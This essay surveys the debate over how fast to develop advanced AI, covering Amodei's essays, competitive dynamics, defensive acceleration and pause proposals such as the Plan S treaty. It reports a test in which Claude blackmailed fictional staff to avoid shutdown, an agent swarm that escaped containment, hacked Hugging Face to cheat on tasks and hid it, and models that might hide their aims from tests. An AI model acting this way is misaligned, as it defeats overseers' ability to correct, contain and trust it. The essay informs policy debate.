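# Steering the transition to advanced AI: speed, safety and delay under competition

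## The outcomes at stake and the race to advanced AI

Advanced AI is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds the best human experts across most intellectual work. A few American companies and their counterparts in China are competing to build it. Many of the people involved expect great benefits but also think it could end in disaster, which has led to a long argument about how fast to develop it. Some developers hold that the danger depends on how people build and govern the technology, so careful builders can steer towards good outcomes while the competition goes on. Others argue that competition removes the choices that matter, and that development should pause until researchers know how to make the technology safe.

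The lower and upper ends of the range are usually called "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and "superintelligence". *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) uses "superintelligence" for general AI that greatly outstrips human cognitive capacities. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) more concretely describes a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can do anything on a computer that a remote worker can, and keeps working on a task for days or weeks without supervision. It works at 10 to 100 times human speed, and the hardware that trained it can run millions of copies, so one finished model amounts to the skilled workforce of a country.

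Part of that workforce could do AI research. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build more capable AI models, and it comes in degrees. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that it has been speeding up progress since about the summer of 2026. Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, reserves the term for a stronger form, in which models build their successors without relying on people to adjust them. Evidence that the weaker form has begun does not show when the stronger one will arrive.

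### What could go well

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicts that advanced AI would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, and often make them long after they became possible. Biologists knew about the bacterial system behind CRISPR, a method of editing genes, from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see its use. He concludes that a shortage of talent limits progress, and that large numbers of AI researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. But he is very sceptical of getting a century of progress in a single year, because cells grow at their own pace, trials on people take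 time, and some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.

On that schedule he expects medicine to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, cut cancer cases and deaths by 95 percent or more, cure most mental illness and extend the human lifespan to about 150 years. He is less sure about abundance. In his "dream scenario", poor countries grow by 20 percent a year, which would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's 2024 income per head in 5 to 10 years. He says this will not happen by default. He also sees no strong reason to think that AI favours peace and democracy.

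He says himself that these are guesses, and his company sells the product. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, is sympathetic to the later essay but advises policymakers to stay sceptical, since Anthropic's soaring value may bias its chief executive's analysis. But academics without that stake have drawn up a similar list. Bostrom and colleagues, then at Oxford, expect large gains in health, lifespan and well-being if superintelligence arrives this century, which they assume rather than argue for. They also note that anyone who cares a great deal about their own survival, or their family's, has a reason to want the technology soon enough to be saved by it.

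### What could go badly, and what lies between

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei sets out the dangers of advanced AI by imagining that 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appear somewhere in the world in about 2027. He then asks what a national security adviser would worry about.

One worry is that nobody will control advanced AI systems. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Developers cannot yet do this reliably, because training a model is closer to growing something than to building it. In one laboratory test, Anthropic told its model Claude that it would be shut down, and Claude sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees responsible for the shutdown. Models from other leading developers often did the same. Critics call such tests artificial, but Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar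 traps that look obvious only afterwards. He considers loss of control a real risk of uncertain size, but rejects the view that it is inevitable, or even probable on first principles. Outside these test scenarios, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a contained environment in the summer of 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on their assigned tasks. Martin adds that the agents concealed what they were doing. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small.

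Advanced AI might also help people who want to do harm. Most people who can make a biological weapon today are highly trained, have careers to lose, and seldom want to kill at random. A model that walks an unskilled user through the work would give that ability to people without the training. According to Amodei, Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models might already double or triple the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. He thinks the best objection is that disturbed individuals may lack the patience for a project that takes months, but he does not want to rely on it.

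A government could use the same workforce to take or keep power. Dictators today need people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. Replacing them with drones and automated surveillance would remove that check. Amodei, who runs an AI company himself, ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the gravest concern, but he also lists democratic governments and AI companies. AI could also concentrate power through wealth, without a coup. Democracy depends partly on the economy needing the population, and a few owners of AI might no longer need it.

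In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they cannot run without them. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP. If AI does the work, income stops going mainly to workers, and their power as consumers shrinks. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens. Firms that keep people in charge lose to firms that do not, and the winners spend their gains on shaping policy and opinion. All of this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted, so Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual systems will not be enough.

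Their argument is about incentives, and the shift they fear has not yet appeared in the labour share they cite, which has held steady for over a century. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, also finds that they openly or tacitly assume uninterrupted technical progress. Still, their argument widens the subject, because competition to *use* AI could do harm even if the competition to build it went safely.

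Advanced AI could lead to many outcomes between the best and worst cases. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose their say over the economy's direction, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford food and land. Amodei describes a world split among autocratic blocs, none able to conquer the others and each free to repress its own population. An engineered epidemic could kill millions without ending civilisation. Diseases might also disappear in any of these scenarios.

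The catastrophe probability is the chance that the transition to advanced AI ends in human extinction or permanent loss of control over AI. Writers differ on which of the middle cases count as catastrophe, so two people who both say "10 percent" may have different events in mind. In the simplest model in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), failure means that everyone dies at once. Kulveit and colleagues would also count a permanent loss of human influence as a catastrophe.

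### Who is competing, and for what

Martin names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI as leading American companies. The money at stake is already large. By the end of October 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $81 billion a year, and it had taken on $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter comparison of the two biggest rivals, puts OpenAI's revenue at about $70 billion a year. Anthropic's commitments are eleven times its yearly revenue, and about half fall due by the end of 2030. They give it as strong a reason to compete as the revenue does, because a company that loses its customers to a better model still has to pay for the computers.

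The first to build advanced AI might also gain a lasting lead. If each generation of AI helps to design the next, the company or country in front could keep pulling away, which Amodei calls a "runaway advantage". The commercial record so far shows little sign of this. According to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), Anthropic began 2025 with about $1 billion in annual revenue, far behind OpenAI, but had overtaken it by the summer of 2026. Revenue is a poor measure of a lead in self-improving models, so these figures don't refute the worry, but the runaway advantage is still only a forecast.

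Companies also give nobler motives. In a statement that Frazier quotes, Anthropic calls its work a bet that, if advanced AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the front. It hopes to use that position to draw its rivals into a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety as well as capability.

Countries race mainly because they fear coming second. Amodei ranks China second to the United States in AI and thinks it is the country most likely to take the lead. A state with a large lead could build better weapons faster, break into its rivals' computers and perhaps find ways around their nuclear deterrent. He wants democracies to develop advanced AI first and to deny China advanced chips, which he estimates China is several years from making in quantity. He expects China to press on whatever others do, given AI's economic and military value and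 the lack of any means to enforce a halt. This is an American executive's reading of Chinese motives, and he offers no direct evidence about what Beijing would accept. But even if he is wrong, each government's suspicion of the other is enough to sustain the race.

The United States also has an economic reason to keep developing AI. Martin cites a projection that AI investment could reach 2.5 percent of US GDP in 2027, so a slowdown at a few companies would hurt the wider economy.

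### Three questions that people run together

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". These two claims need separate evidence. Even if rivals would carry on, a pause could still be desirable if everyone observed it. The benefits of AI may be a reason not to pause, but they do not show that a pause is impossible. A more basic question is whether human choices change the danger at all.

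Amodei argues that the danger from advanced AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can inspect it and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the picture of a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a set chance of disaster. If he is right, an estimate of the probability of catastrophe means little without assumptions about who is building AI, how carefully and how fast. People can agree with him on this without supporting his policy. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a worldwide ban because they think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, but Bostrom observes that they still seem to favour building it after a very long delay. So they too must think that time and effort can lower the risk, though they doubt that anyone in a race will take the time.

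Whether delay is worthwhile depends on two kinds of risk. State risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in a given condition. The standard example, used in the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, is an asteroid strike, which becomes more likely the longer the world goes without a defence. Step risk comes from making an advance, however long it takes, and advanced AI is perhaps the clearest case. Analysts measure state risk with a hazard, the rate at which a catastrophe or death occurs per unit of time, given that it has not happened yet. A hazard of 1 percent a month comes to about 11 percent over a year, because the chance of getting through twelve months is 0.99 to the twelfth power, or about 0.886.

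Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world faces this hazard until it successfully makes the transition to advanced AI, and that the transition carries a 30 percent risk today. Going ahead now gives a 70 percent chance of survival. If the chance of surviving a one-year wait is 0.886, waiting improves the overall odds only if safety work lowers the transition risk below about 21 percent, since 0.886 × 0.79 ≈ 0.70. Waiting is easier to justify when the hazard is smaller or safety work is faster.

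Bostrom counts ordinary deaths among the harms of waiting to build superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, and he compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. The comparison suits a person-affecting view, which judges a policy only by its effects on people who already exist. On an impersonal view, which counts everyone who might ever live, extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing, so a long delay that makes it less likely looks much easier to justify.

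**Can a competitor slow down alone?** A company might believe that the risk can fall and that delay is worthwhile, and still not slow down. Martin describes the frontier developers as caught in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which none will slow down without some assurance that the others won't take advantage, even though their leaders jointly called for a slowdown in September 2026. Bostrom and colleagues write that such a race crowds out spending on safety research, patience while engineers install and test controls, and any control that makes a model slower or more expensive to run. For example, the filters that stop some of Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons account for close to 5 percent of the cost of running those models, and Amodei worries that companies will remove their own filters to save that money.

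Rules also affect what a competitor can do without falling behind. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes what markets reward, and he doubts that the company now winning the race should write the rules. If the same limit bound every competitor, a company would no longer lose ground to the others by obeying it. The limit would have to cover every serious competitor, including those in China.

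## The argument that developers can steer without stopping

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei explains why he helped to found an AI company although he thought AI could end in disaster. His argument has five steps:

1. The chance of catastrophe is not fixed. People can change it, so they have to ask how to build AI as well as whether to.
2. Particular choices change it. Safeguards and testing affect whether a criminal can use a model to make a biological weapon, and careful training and inspection make loss of control less likely. Well-built AI can also help to defend against AI that others build carelessly.
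3. Many companies and countries are able to build advanced AI, so it would probably arrive even if one careful company stayed out.
4. A company that builds carefully can make its rivals more careful too.
5. The world is therefore safer with that company than without it.

Amodei doesn't state the second half of step 3, but the argument depends on it. If one company could prevent advanced AI by staying out, that might be the safest choice. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that not building the technology either deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

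The conclusion is only that catastrophe is less likely with the company than without it, so it would hold even if the probabilities were 30 and 35 percent. Amodei also makes the much bolder claim that the right choices can make the risks "very small", which the five steps do not establish.

### How one company could change the others

Step 4 is the race to the top. Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice it was known for, and that he asks each of them to name that practice to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always take more interest in it. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. Anthropic also publishes its safety methods, which rivals can use without inventing them, and its risk analyses, which help the public oversee the industry. Amodei compares this to Adam Smith's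 invisible hand, because nobody has to direct it and people tend to underestimate it.

Even some critics accept part of this. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, calls the company's strategy deeply flawed but thinks it has probably improved some competitors' safety practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in the newsletter commentary *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruiting mechanism but worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice they hardly care about, which would give its rivals a false idea of what attracts staff.

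Competition for staff should also spread some good practices more easily than others. A rival that publishes a risk report loses little and may please its recruits, but one that slows its research could lose its best customers, along with recruits who want to work on the strongest model. Many good practices could therefore spread without developers slowing their research.

Amodei also admits that the race to the top works best for the company in front, which has more influence over the others, but that being in front speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has handled this imperfectly, and that it has often given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission. He concedes that a company can also set an example from behind, though with less influence. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to lead, arguing that by leading, Anthropic draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence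 as well as a race towards better practice.

Suppose the careful company's example lowers the probability of catastrophe from 20 percent to 15 percent, but its presence also brings advanced AI forward by a year. Without the company, researchers would have used that year to lower the probability from 20 percent to 14 percent. The company has then raised the risk by one percentage point, even though all its rivals have become more careful because of it.

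### The argument for winning first

Amodei writes that the race to the top is not an attempt to finish safe AI before somebody else finishes unsafe AI, although many people interpret the argument for having a careful company at the front as a plan to win.

Other people do defend such a plan. The blogger Scott Alexander calls one version "Plan C". According to *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026), the most safety-minded companies would build very powerful AI as fast as they can, well before anyone else, then spend their lead on making it safe and release it just before less careful rivals caught up. ("SURA" stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", the advice to quit a reckless AI company at once and warn the world, which Alexander opposes.) Alexander sees Plan C as a fallback. In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), he says he would prefer a mutual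 pause that includes governments or, failing that, a pause among the most safety-minded companies.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that Plan C works in practice just like the openly nationalist plans to dominate AI. In both cases, a group decides that it is the good side and speeds up to act before the bad side becomes dangerous. Other groups can reason the same way, so the plan gives each of them a reason to speed up too.

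The national version of the argument concerns China. David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", warns that the United States could lose a lead of six to nine months through overregulation (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). Amodei accepts the premise, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He rejects the idea that his company exists to build AI first, but he relies on the need to be first when he explains why democracies should not pause.

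In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". It is unclear which capabilities the lead would cover, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would turn into military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. If AI did become powerful enough to outweigh those factors, Bauschard sees no reason to assume the United States would still control it.

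A short lead is also of little use for safety. In September Amodei estimated that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. CA23 predicts that Anthropic will end up less than a month ahead of its competitors. Sacks claims that the United States leads China by six to nine months, but even that is less than a year, and American companies could use that time for safety only if they also stopped racing one another.

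CA23 infers from Anthropic's behaviour that the company is following this plan anyway. On that reading, Anthropic is racing to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, and will then pause to use its lead for alignment research before going on to superintelligence. Amodei's account of the race to the top contradicts this, but from outside the two strategies look much alike until the leading company has to decide whether to stop.

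### The claim that speed and safety go together

Jensen Huang sees much less conflict between speed and safety. He runs Nvidia, which makes most of its money from chips that AI companies buy. CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed* (2026) reports that he wants the industry to go "as fast as we can". He argues that better technology tends to be safer. The Korea Daily's *Jensen Huang — AI Safety and Development Must Accelerate Together* (2026) gives his examples: newer chatbots invent fewer facts, and cars gained automatic emergency braking as their engines improved.

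Huang also expects AI companies to change how they divide their effort. In an interview described in the Chinese article *黄仁勋专访火力全开* (小金牙, 2026), he says that more people work on the safety of air travel than on designing new aircraft, and that AI is going through the same transition from research to mass production. Nvidia puts about 80 percent of its effort into checking its designs. Huang thinks most AI companies now put 80 percent into capability and that this balance will reverse, according to *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026).

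Huang advises companies not to ship unsafe products. He rejects the argument, made in a letter signed by more than 1,300 employees of AI companies, that competition stops each company from slowing down alone. He says nobody forces them to release untested products. Sacks likewise told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks thinks product liability and market pressure already discipline them, and that he opposes suspending antitrust law to let them agree on a pace.

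This argument works well for faults that customers notice. A company whose chatbot invents facts loses users, and a company that sells a car with bad brakes gets sued. But OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during testing, so a decision not to ship them would have come too late. Huang treats that incident as an engineering failure. He thinks the testers should have isolated the agents and told them which methods were off limits. If companies say they cannot contain their experiments, he told his interviewer, "we have to shut the labs down". That is harsher than anything Amodei proposes, though Huang plainly doesn't expect it to be necessary.

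Liability also has limits. A court can make a company pay for a crash, but a company cannot pay damages that exceed its assets, and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says he wants to keep product liability and add regulation, since neither is enough alone. Progress has also made some dangers worse, because the advances that made chatbots more accurate also made them better at hacking. Amodei notes that current models are capable of significant deception and cyberattacks, while the models of 2023 were not.

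In August 2026 Huang said that companies should pace themselves if they felt out of control, but within weeks he put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero, as Dina (2026) recounts in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*. Even people who want fast progress can favor pacing, as Rao (2026) does in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* under the motto "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI".

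### Speeding up defences

Buterin would speed up technologies that help people protect themselves, such as more secure software or better protection against epidemics, rather than those that make attacks easier. He has called this "defensive acceleration". Unlike Huang, Buterin does not assume that progress in general makes people safer, so his approach requires somebody to pick the protective technologies and develop them faster than the threats.

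It also spreads power more widely than Plan C. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), Buterin wants broader access to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He would also split model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, presumably so that no single holder controls them. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) adds cryptographic checks and international oversight. Safety would then not depend on one company keeping a decisive lead and using it well.

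Many tools that help defenders also help attackers. A model that finds security flaws for engineers to repair will find the same flaws for a thief, who may exploit them before everyone has installed the repair. Open access makes misuse harder to prevent, because a developer's filters do not apply to someone who runs a copy of the model on their own computers. Relying on one trusted company avoids that problem but leaves everyone exposed if the company turns out to be untrustworthy.

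### How Amodei's view moved

Amodei still argues that developers can steer AI, but he has changed his mind about what careful developers should do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he writes that the pause proposed in 2023 "made little sense" because researchers could not have used the time. The models were too weak to show the behaviour that worried researchers. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

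Amodei was wary of early regulation for a similar reason. In 2023 and 2024, as he recalls in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic thought that laws written in advance would probably miss the real dangers. It therefore supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests, and to report serious safety incidents. In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei still wanted only limited rules. He thought there was a decent chance that much stronger action would become necessary, but he wanted better evidence of "imminent, concrete danger" first. He also judged that "our odds are good" if people acted decisively and carefully.

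Later that year, Amodei became convinced by the capabilities of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview that the most capable models threatened computer security. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he moved from calling for disclosure to calling for compulsory testing by outsiders, modelled on how the US government certifies aircraft. He wanted the government to be able to block a model that posed an unacceptable risk in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or automated AI research.

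By September Amodei wanted developers to slow down. AI was now speeding up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had shown what a badly aligned swarm might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also thought researchers could now make good use of extra time, because current models offered "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what goes wrong. The change fits his January rule that stronger evidence would justify stronger action.

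Amodei's old objection to a pause no longer applies. If extra time was useless in 2023 because the models were too weak to study, it is useful now. In November he still rejected a general pause, because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. The last of these is not a reason against a pause, since a pause might be what makes it possible to build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. The case for pausing before then presumes instead that developers should show the technology is safe before they continue.

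### Are developers free to make these choices?

Risk can depend on human choices even if nobody in a race is free to make the right ones. In Quartz's reading of Amodei's own January essay, the prize is so valuable that nobody competing for it can be trusted to slow down.

Anthropic's waiting period is a good test of this argument. Amodei suggests that the law should stop developers from using a much stronger new model to improve later ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days on its own, as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that Anthropic is six model generations away from a model it could no longer stop. Its 14-day waits would then add up to 84 days of delay. The longer waits would total 360 to 540 days, which reaches the lower end of the "extra year or two" that Amodei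 thinks could greatly reduce the risk. Both totals are generous because they assume that no progress happens while developers wait.

Häggström objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait without guarantees from OpenAI and other competitors. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. Amodei answers by proposing a limit that binds every competitor at once. This is reasonable, but proposing it means accepting much of the objection. Developers can steer the outcome only as far as competition allows, and beyond that the important choices belong to governments.

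The five steps compare building carefully with not existing, but a company may also be able to stop for a while. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a leading developer halt its capabilities research, move those staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody follows. Irving admits that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its pause was influencing others, and that companies rarely act on such evidence. Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2026) in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, is unsure whether it is moral to build a deadly technology on the grounds that others would build it less safely. But he is confident that anyone who does so has a duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances of the race, and he thinks Anthropic falls short of that duty.

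### Do they know which choices are right?

Mowshowitz complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. He describes Amodei as believing that "operational excellence" and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable. Mowshowitz accepts that careless developers can make things much worse, and that safeguards solve most problems with today's models. But he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence, so persuading every rival to match them would not be enough. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company looks great if its methods can solve the problems, but that things look grim for everyone if the problems go well beyond what those methods can handle.

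Amodei offers an argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*, though it is mainly a reply to pessimists, who reason that a model trained on many different tasks will learn to seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Amodei answers that this assumes a model with one narrow goal that it pursues relentlessly, but Anthropic's researchers find that models take on a wide range of humanlike motives from the human writing they learn from. He thinks people who don't build AI systems put too much trust in neat theories about how those systems will behave.

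This is a good reason to doubt that catastrophe is inevitable, but it also counts against confidence that the risk can become very small. If nobody can predict a model's behaviour from theory, careful training can't be guaranteed to work on a far more capable one. Amodei lists ways in which a model could turn dangerous without any general drive for power, for example by concluding that it is in a video game and has to defeat all the other players. His better reply, from September, is that researchers can now study real failures. How far that research will get is an empirical question. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thinks that until it is settled, the people building something that might kill everyone are the ones who need a very good reason to continue.

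### Should the company in front set the pace?

Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere but doesn't think that matters much. He argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic because they would require its rivals to adopt tests that Anthropic already runs. He also argues that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a newsletter introducing that critique, Karpf (2026) writes that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned".

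Karpf's main example is Amodei's plan to have outside evaluators work inside each company, with the same kind of access as employees. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Karpf replies that bank supervision works only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also argues that evaluators who earn a fifth of what the engineers beside them earn will eventually apply for jobs at the company. Karpf thinks the arrangement would look more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

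Karpf goes too far when he says that Amodei wants to trust the industry to regulate itself. Amodei has asked governments to make the evaluators compulsory and to take the power to block dangerous models. In the November passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei adds that federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits.

The worry about self-interest is harder to dismiss. In October, Mowshowitz judged that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. Legislators can take up Amodei's ideas, some of which Karpf calls potentially good, without letting Anthropic write the details. But they would need inspectors who understand the models and whose careers do not depend on the companies that build them.

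## The argument for pausing first

Advocates of pausing first think developers should stop now and continue only once someone has shown that advanced AI can be built safely. Their argument has two main versions, which differ on whether slow, careful development could succeed.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the more extreme case that superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" would kill everyone, and that only an enforced global ban can prevent this. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, turn that conclusion into a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

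The argument for pausing first starts from how developers make a model. An automated training process sets hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers, and nobody can adjust those numbers by hand to give the model a particular goal. So nobody can say with confidence how the model will act in situations unlike its training. Developers have also failed at easier problems. Users can still trick models into giving forbidden answers, and models cheat on tasks and lie despite efforts to stop them. A misaligned superintelligence might kill people deliberately to stop them from building a competitor, or kill them as a side effect of pursuing some other goal.

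The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, is nearly as gloomy about the race but thinks slow development could succeed. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) responds for the group to Amodei's claim that the right choices can make the risk "very small". Lifland thinks making the risk that small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He therefore argues that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks it should resume only if the talks fail and China seems determined to race regardless.

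### What the argument rests on

Both versions assume that an error could be irreversible. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive AI-assisted terrorism, mass unemployment or a war AI helped start, but could not recover if AI systems permanently took control. The assumption therefore applies only to systems capable of taking such control, so today's accidents, such as the Hugging Face hack, don't test it.

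If such an error is irreversible, developers may not get a second attempt. Engineers usually learn from failure. When an aircraft crashes, investigators find the cause and the next design is safer. Nobody could do this after a superintelligence had taken over. But developers will first have years of failures in weaker models to learn from, so the strength of the argument depends largely on whether those lessons also apply to a superintelligence.

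Safety tests may not reveal a dangerous model, because a capable model could recognise a test and behave well until it no longer had to. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström (2026) criticises Amodei for saying in a podcast that everyone in Washington would know if AI had reached the level of a "country of geniuses". Häggström replies that a misaligned superintelligence might hide its intelligence or its aims, and that research, some of it by Anthropic, suggests that present models are beginning to understand their own situation.

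If weak models reveal little about superintelligence, researchers who spend a pause studying them will learn little too, which is also a problem for people who want to pause now. Bostrom argues that a pause improves safety most if it comes late, once researchers have the dangerous system itself and can test it in confinement. Scher and colleagues think that is too late, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and once one exists, governments have to control everyone who might run it as well as everyone who might train another. According to Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest genetically engineering a team of "supergeniuses" to guide the transition. Waiting for cleverer researchers is one of the few reasons left to pause now if researchers can't learn enough from present models.

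The last assumption is that waiting keeps options open, because people can still build superintelligence later, whereas they can't undo a loss of control. This assumption holds for humanity as a whole but not for every person, since those who die in the meantime lose the chance to benefit. Pausing may also not remain an option. Scher and colleagues warn that a halt will become harder to enforce as chips spread and governments build secret computing centres.

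Yudkowsky and Soares need one further premise, that present methods almost certainly fail. If they are right, the length of the American lead hardly matters, because the winner of the race dies with everyone else. The AI Futures Project does not need near-certainty, but its argument requires that safety work lowers the risk, that it does so slowly, and that no country has enough of a lead to do the work alone. It can also accept resuming development as a last resort, which would make no sense to someone who expected every superintelligence built with present methods to be fatal.

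Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify a ban, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. But the benefits of AI count for much more at 10 percent than at near-certainty, and people can reasonably disagree about the trade-off. Häggström thinks developers should at least have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they make that trade-off on everyone's behalf.

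### Plan S: stop until it is safe

The AI Futures Project calls the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues "Plan S". Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition of as many countries as possible in limiting both the computing used to train AI and the research that makes training more efficient.

The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what went into DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. To enforce this, governments would trace existing AI chips through sales records, power consumption, inspections and whistleblowers, and track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. People could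 keep using existing AI, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

The limits on research are the most intrusive part of the treaty, and Scher and colleagues say they regret them. But better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability to about a third each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without approval. A single discovery can bring faster progress, as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, did when it brought roughly two years' worth at once. The treaty would therefore ban research towards more capable general AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews and whistleblower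 programmes.

The halt could last for decades. It would end when alignment researchers had a track record of solving problems over several years and had agreed on methods that work for superintelligence, among other conditions. Scher and colleagues leave the details open.

Plan S may already need revising. Its drafters wanted to stop development before AI could do much of AI research, because such AI could find better algorithms that make limits on chips useless. If AI is already speeding up its own development, as Amodei reports, limits on training may no longer be enough, and the treaty would also have to control how people use existing models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this would require more invasive measures.

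### Plans A and B: go slowly together, or slowly alone

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, under which AI development continues at a much slower pace. The project does not expect governments to follow this plan. In its scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The project chose these dates to make the scenario concrete, and would like a deal soon.

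Under Plan A, developers would publish all their AI research, so governments could see what everyone was doing and safety methods would spread quickly. Dozens of companies around the world would also catch up with the leaders. This is partly a safeguard against tyranny, because the project fears that even a well-aligned superintelligence would leave a handful of people in control of the most powerful technology on earth. The plan also includes "mutually assured compute destruction". If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the computing capacity that the other had built under it, for instance with kill switches, so a country that broke the deal could not use its new chips to pull ahead.

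Unlike Plan S, Plan A gives researchers stronger models to study, but somebody has to judge at each step whether the next model is safe to build. Plan S avoids that judgment while it lasts. But if it broke down after ten years, the race could restart when people had little more experience of advanced systems than they have now.

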